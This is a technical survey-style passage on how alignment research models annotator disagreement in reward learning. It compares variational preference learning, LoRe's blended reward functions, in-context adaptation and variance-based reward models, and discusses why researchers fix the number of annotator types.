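Alignment work has made little use of infinite mixtures, partly because many methods for handling disagreement do not sort annotators into types at all. Those that do usually use finite mixtures. The section on heterogeneous feedback in Liu and colleagues' survey covers annotator reliabilities, annotator characteristics and personalized reward models, but not infinite mixtures. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) divides methods for handling disagreement into those that use information about annotators to learn rewards for groups or individuals, and those that give each response a distribution of rewards instead of a single number.

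### A vector for each person

Variational preference learning (VPL) describes each annotator by a short vector z instead of a type. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, train two networks together. An encoder reads some of an annotator's answers and outputs a normal distribution q(z). A reward model takes z as an extra input and predicts the annotator's other answers. Training maximizes

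average of log σ(r(x, chosen, z) − r(x, rejected, z)) − KL(q(z), p(z)),

where p(z) is a prior and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q is from it. The first term improves the predictions, and the second keeps q near the prior unless the answers justify moving it. The encoder plays the part of the E-step in EM, but it returns a region of a continuous space instead of K probabilities. A new annotator requires no further training.

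Poddar and colleagues tested VPL on simulated annotators who always preferred the response with the higher score on one attribute, such as helpfulness or honesty. With two such annotators, a GPT-2 reward model trained with VPL was right 74.8% of the time, compared with 49.8% for a single Bradley–Terry model. With four, accuracy was 61.5% for VPL and 53.5% for the single model. The single model did badly partly because the researchers had removed the pairs on which all annotators agreed. With two annotators, the encoder's vectors formed two clear clusters, so a continuous model can represent discrete types when they exist.

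Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, use a simpler description. They learn B reward functions from everybody's answers and give annotator j a personal blend of them:

r_j(x, y) = w_j1 R_1(x, y) + … + w_jB R_B(x, y),

where the weights are non-negative and sum to 1. Gradient descent fits the shared functions and the weights together. For a new annotator, it fits only the B weights. If every annotator put all their weight on one function, this would be a finite mixture with hard assignment and B types. LoRe also allows everything in between, although the developer still has to choose B.

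In one simulation, LoRe had a larger advantage over a single Bradley–Terry model when users fell into distinct types. The simulated users blended ten existing reward models. In the most diverse setting, where almost every user followed just one of the ten, LoRe predicted 93.8% of choices correctly and the Bradley–Terry model 86.4%. When users blended the ten more evenly, the figures were 96.0% and 93.2%.

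*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* uses the same decomposition to follow changes in values. It keeps the shared functions fixed and periodically fits weights for newly recruited annotators. The resulting reward models form a jury that votes on candidate responses. Weights can be negative, so one person can dislike what another likes. In a simulation, the fitted weights ranked 86% to 91% of response pairs in the same order as the annotators' true weights. But the shared functions were six moral dimensions set by hand, and the simulated annotators valued those same six. Like an infinite mixture built on frozen features, the method cannot express a new value that lies outside the shared functions.

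A third approach trains a model to adapt to new people without refitting. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* gives a transformer a few of a person's choices as part of its input, and the transformer predicts the next one. In the version the paper analyses, the transformer averages the feature differences between chosen and rejected responses, then multiplies the average by a matrix learned from earlier people to get the new person's weights.

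This estimate is biased for people unlike those in the training data. Suppose the two responses in every pair differ by 1 on a single feature. For someone whose weight on that feature is β, the average difference between the chosen and rejected responses is tanh(β/2), which is 0.46 for β = 1 and 0.96 for β = 4. A multiplier that is correct for β = 1 would therefore give an estimate of 2.1 for someone whose weight is 4. Response times can remove the bias because they indicate how strong a preference is. Under a standard model of decision-making, the reward difference is proportional to the average choice (coded as +1 or −1) divided by the average response time. In data from 42 people choosing food, adding response times raised accuracy from 63.1% to 70.5% for people unlike those in the training data, given 16 examples of their choices.

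The paper concludes that adaptation from binary choices alone is impossible, but its theorem covers only a single layer with linear attention. In the example, a nonlinear function could recover the weight of 4 from the average of 0.96. The method also still relies on types, because its theory averages choices and times over several annotators who share a reward function, and someone has to group those annotators first.

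### Disagreement without identities

Some methods need only the share of annotators who preferred each response. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues learn a weighted set of reward functions that reproduces these shares. If 30% of annotators prefer A to B, then reward functions with a total weight of 0.3 should score A higher. They add one reward model at a time, train it on the current set's remaining errors, and then readjust all the weights.

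A small set is enough for this purpose. If one could use the true reward functions of k randomly chosen annotators, weighted equally, the expected squared error would be p(1 − p)/k for a pair where a share p of annotators prefers one response. This is at most 1/(4k), so 25 functions would bring the average error down to at most 0.01 for a population of any size. In tests with Llama-3-8B on four datasets, two to four learned functions were often enough to beat the best possible single function, and the gains tapered off at about six. This comparison makes a single reward model look worse than it is, because it assumes the model assigns all of the share to one response, when a Bradley–Terry model can also predict a 70–30 split.

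The members of such a set are not types. Halpern and colleagues accept that they cannot recover the true groups without knowing the annotators' identities, and they aim only to match the shares.

Other researchers represent disagreement as a variance. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, found that annotators disagreed on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, another preference dataset. They give each response a normal distribution of rewards and learn its variance from the strength of annotators' preferences. A reward difference below 0.5 counts as a tie and one above 1.5 as a significant preference. If two responses have equal average rewards, plain votes would split 50–50 whether the reward difference had a standard deviation of 1 or 3. The model, however, predicts 38% ties and 13% significant preferences in the first case, and 13% ties and 62% significant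 preferences in the second.

On MultiPref, this model was as accurate as a Bradley–Terry model trained on majority votes (66.4% against 66.3%) and better at detecting divisive pairs. Given one divisive pair and one other pair, it ranked the divisive one as more divisive 62% of the time, compared with 46% for the Bradley–Terry model. This helps flag prompts, but it does not show who disagrees or whether the same people disagree each time.

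Without information about strength, the variance has no fixed scale. The usual formula is

P(A beats B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, μ is a response's average reward and s is its standard deviation. Doubling every μ and every s changes nothing. Fang and colleagues fix the scale with two more labels for each response, which record whether its quality exceeds a low threshold and a high one. If the thresholds are −1 and 1, and a response exceeds them with probabilities 0.84 and 0.5, its average must be 1 and its standard deviation 2. However, Fang and colleagues take these labels from another reward model or a language model acting as judge, so the fitted variance may partly reflect that source instead of disagreement among people.

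### Why those who use types fix their number

The reasons researchers give concern the usefulness of types in general and the resources they require, not the Dirichlet process in particular. Explaining why they have neglected infinite mixtures therefore takes some inference.

Researchers do say that the computation needed for training limits the number of types. Halpern and colleagues note that their training time grows in proportion to the number of reward models. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* criticizes fixed sets of reward models because they need computationally intensive retraining when new kinds of people appear. Training computation is a strong argument against using many types in a method such as EM-DPO, which trains a whole language model for each type.

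It is much weaker for reward models that share most of their parameters. In Bose and colleagues' experiments, each additional reward function adds only 4,096 parameters. Low-rank adapters, which express the change to a weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices, also add few parameters. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, an adapter of rank 32 has about 262,000 parameters, compared with 16.8 million in the matrix itself. Bose and colleagues also point to earlier methods that train one language model for each shared reward function and combine these models to suit any weighting of the functions, so even personalized responses can be produced without a language model for every type.

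A plausible inference is that EM is also popular because its M-step is ordinary training on weighted data, whereas a Gibbs sampler would redraw every type's parameters thousands of times. Based on the training times that Chidambaram and colleagues report for four separate policies, one round of EM-DPO takes about an hour. At that rate, the 20,000 sweeps that Caron and colleagues ran for the college applications would take more than two years. Adding a new type would also be hard, because a network with randomly drawn weights would not predict any annotator's answers.

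But this explains only why researchers avoid sampling the weights of large networks. It does not explain why they fix K. A developer could keep EM, as Krueger and colleagues did for motorists' route choices, and give the shares a stick-breaking prior, cut off at, say, 20 types. If n_k is the total membership probability of type k, a simple update for the fraction that this type takes of the remaining stick is

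v_k = (1 + n_k) / (1 + α + n_k + n_(k+1) + n_(k+2) + …).

The reward models would train exactly as before. If α = 1 and 1,500 annotators were split 900 to 600 between the first two types, the shares of these types would be 0.600 and 0.399, leaving less than 0.001 for all the others. VPL is already a Bayesian method that trains by gradient descent, so researchers in this field have not avoided priors over annotators altogether.

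Researchers have little reason to infer K when their benchmarks have a known number of groups. Zhang and colleagues observe that earlier work on diverse preferences simulated disagreements, and that researchers chose the features and frequencies of those disagreements. Poddar and colleagues say they had to create their own data because realistic preferences from diverse users did not exist at scale. It is an inference that this made a fixed K seem natural, but it fits the EM methods well, since most of them set K to match groups that researchers had constructed. It does not explain why Bose and colleagues, who later had better data with comparisons from more than a thousand real people, chose personal weights over any kind of type.

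Missing annotator identities better explain why alignment work avoids types than why it fixes their number, because finite mixtures fitted with EM need identities to link a person's answers just as infinite mixtures do. MultiPref and HelpSteer2 came with only combined labels until Zhang and colleagues released the individual annotations, and Halpern and colleagues designed their method to work without identities. Some datasets do include identities. *PEARL* (2026) describes PRISM as the only public dataset that combines lasting user identities, stated preferences, numerical ratings and several candidate responses. The TL;DR dataset of summaries has also identified its annotators since 2020.

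Deployment is another reason to want few types. Halpern and colleagues prefer a small set of reward functions because it is easier to train, tune and deploy, and because extreme personalization could reinforce biases and create echo chambers. Kim and colleagues likewise leave the choice of K to whoever has to validate the robot policies. However, the number of models to release need not equal the number of types to infer. A developer could find twelve types and release the three models that together serve them best. If the developer fixed K at three from the start, they could not see which annotators those models serve badly.

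Finally, researchers who measure average accuracy have little incentive to get K exactly right. Halpern and colleagues report diminishing gains from larger sets, and Zuccato and colleagues' finite and infinite mixtures predicted film preferences about equally well. This may have discouraged researchers from trying infinite mixtures, though that is again an inference. A serious weakness of the argument is that average accuracy barely reflects small groups. If a new type raised accuracy from 50% to 90% for 1% of annotators, overall accuracy would rise by only 0.4 points. Results in Bose and colleagues' experiments typically varied by about one point between random splits of the data, so a benchmark of this kind would probably miss the improvement.

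The best explanations for a fixed K seem to be that the benchmarks had a known number of types and that K had little effect on average accuracy, so researchers had little reason to infer it. Cost and missing annotator identifiers better explain why others did not use types at all.

### Do annotators' tastes form types?

People may not fall into types. Bose and colleagues argue that predefined groups can overlook differences among their members. Halpern and colleagues go further and argue that preferences depend so much on context that a group may have no stable preference across prompts. An infinite mixture does not need predefined groups, but it still gives all members of a type the same reward function in every context.

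Types are also an inefficient description if tastes vary independently. Suppose annotators vary independently in three tastes, which are whether they like long answers, lists and headings, and technical detail. The population then has eight types. Ten such tastes would produce 1,024 types, whereas a model with one weight per taste needs only ten numbers for each annotator. Under a Dirichlet process with α = 1, the expected number of types among 1,500 annotators is about eight, so many annotators with different tastes would have to share a type.

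Disagreements about language-model responses have several sources. Zhang and colleagues found that length played a part in 38% of the disagreements they examined in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Formatting played a part in 20% and 32%, and ambiguous prompts in about a fifth of the disagreements in each dataset. But they classified pairs of responses rather than annotators. If the annotators who like long answers also tend to like headings and technical detail, a few types might still describe the annotators well.

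Bose and colleagues made the most direct comparison on real annotators. They used 40 people who had compared summaries for TL;DR and 1,286 participants in PRISM, and split each group into newcomers and people whose answers helped train the shared model. PAL, an earlier method, describes each person as a blend of prototype users.

| Method | TL;DR, training users | TL;DR, newcomers | PRISM, training users | PRISM, newcomers |
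|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Bradley–Terry model | 63.2% | 64.3% | 64.0% | 61.0% |
| VPL | 63.4% | 62.7% | 64.6% | 58.2% |
| PAL | 64.4% | 63.8% | 70.8% | 59.0% |
| LoRe | 66.2% | 66.7% | 71.0% | 71.0% |

On TL;DR, LoRe beat the single model by a believable two or three points after seeing 50 answers from each newcomer. The ten-point gain for newcomers to PRISM is harder to believe, because LoRe had fewer than four answers from each of them, and VPL and PAL did worse than no personalization. Other researchers' pooled models score about the same as the Bradley–Terry model in the table. *PEBS* (2026) reports 64.0% for people outside the training data, and *P-GenRM* (2026) reports about 63% for a fine-tuned Bradley–Terry model. A weak baseline therefore explains little of LoRe's lead.

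If the gain comes from personal tastes, predicting one person's choices with another person's reward function should lower accuracy. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) tested this on PRISM and Community Alignment, another preference dataset, and found a difference of about zero on both. In a simulated population with strong differences, the same method showed an advantage of 0.33 to 0.40 for a person's own reward function, so it would probably have detected large differences among real people too. It could have missed smaller ones, especially with few answers per person. Applying the same swap to LoRe's weights would show whether its ten points come from personal tastes or from some other difference in training.

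Direct evidence for discrete groups is weaker still. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026) divided 21 annotators into two groups and trained a reward model for each. The two models were right 53.2% and 52.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for one model trained on everyone. All three did little better than guessing, and the small differences between them could easily be due to chance.

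These results favour neither types nor a continuum. Distinguishing the two requires several linked answers per person. Bose and colleagues took about four training answers per person from PRISM, which is hardly enough, but PRISM contains more. The data used in *PEBS* have about 19 pairs per participant. An analyst could fit an infinite mixture, a single normal distribution over personal weights, and LoRe to the same features, then compare their predictions on withheld answers, on average and for the worst-predicted annotators.
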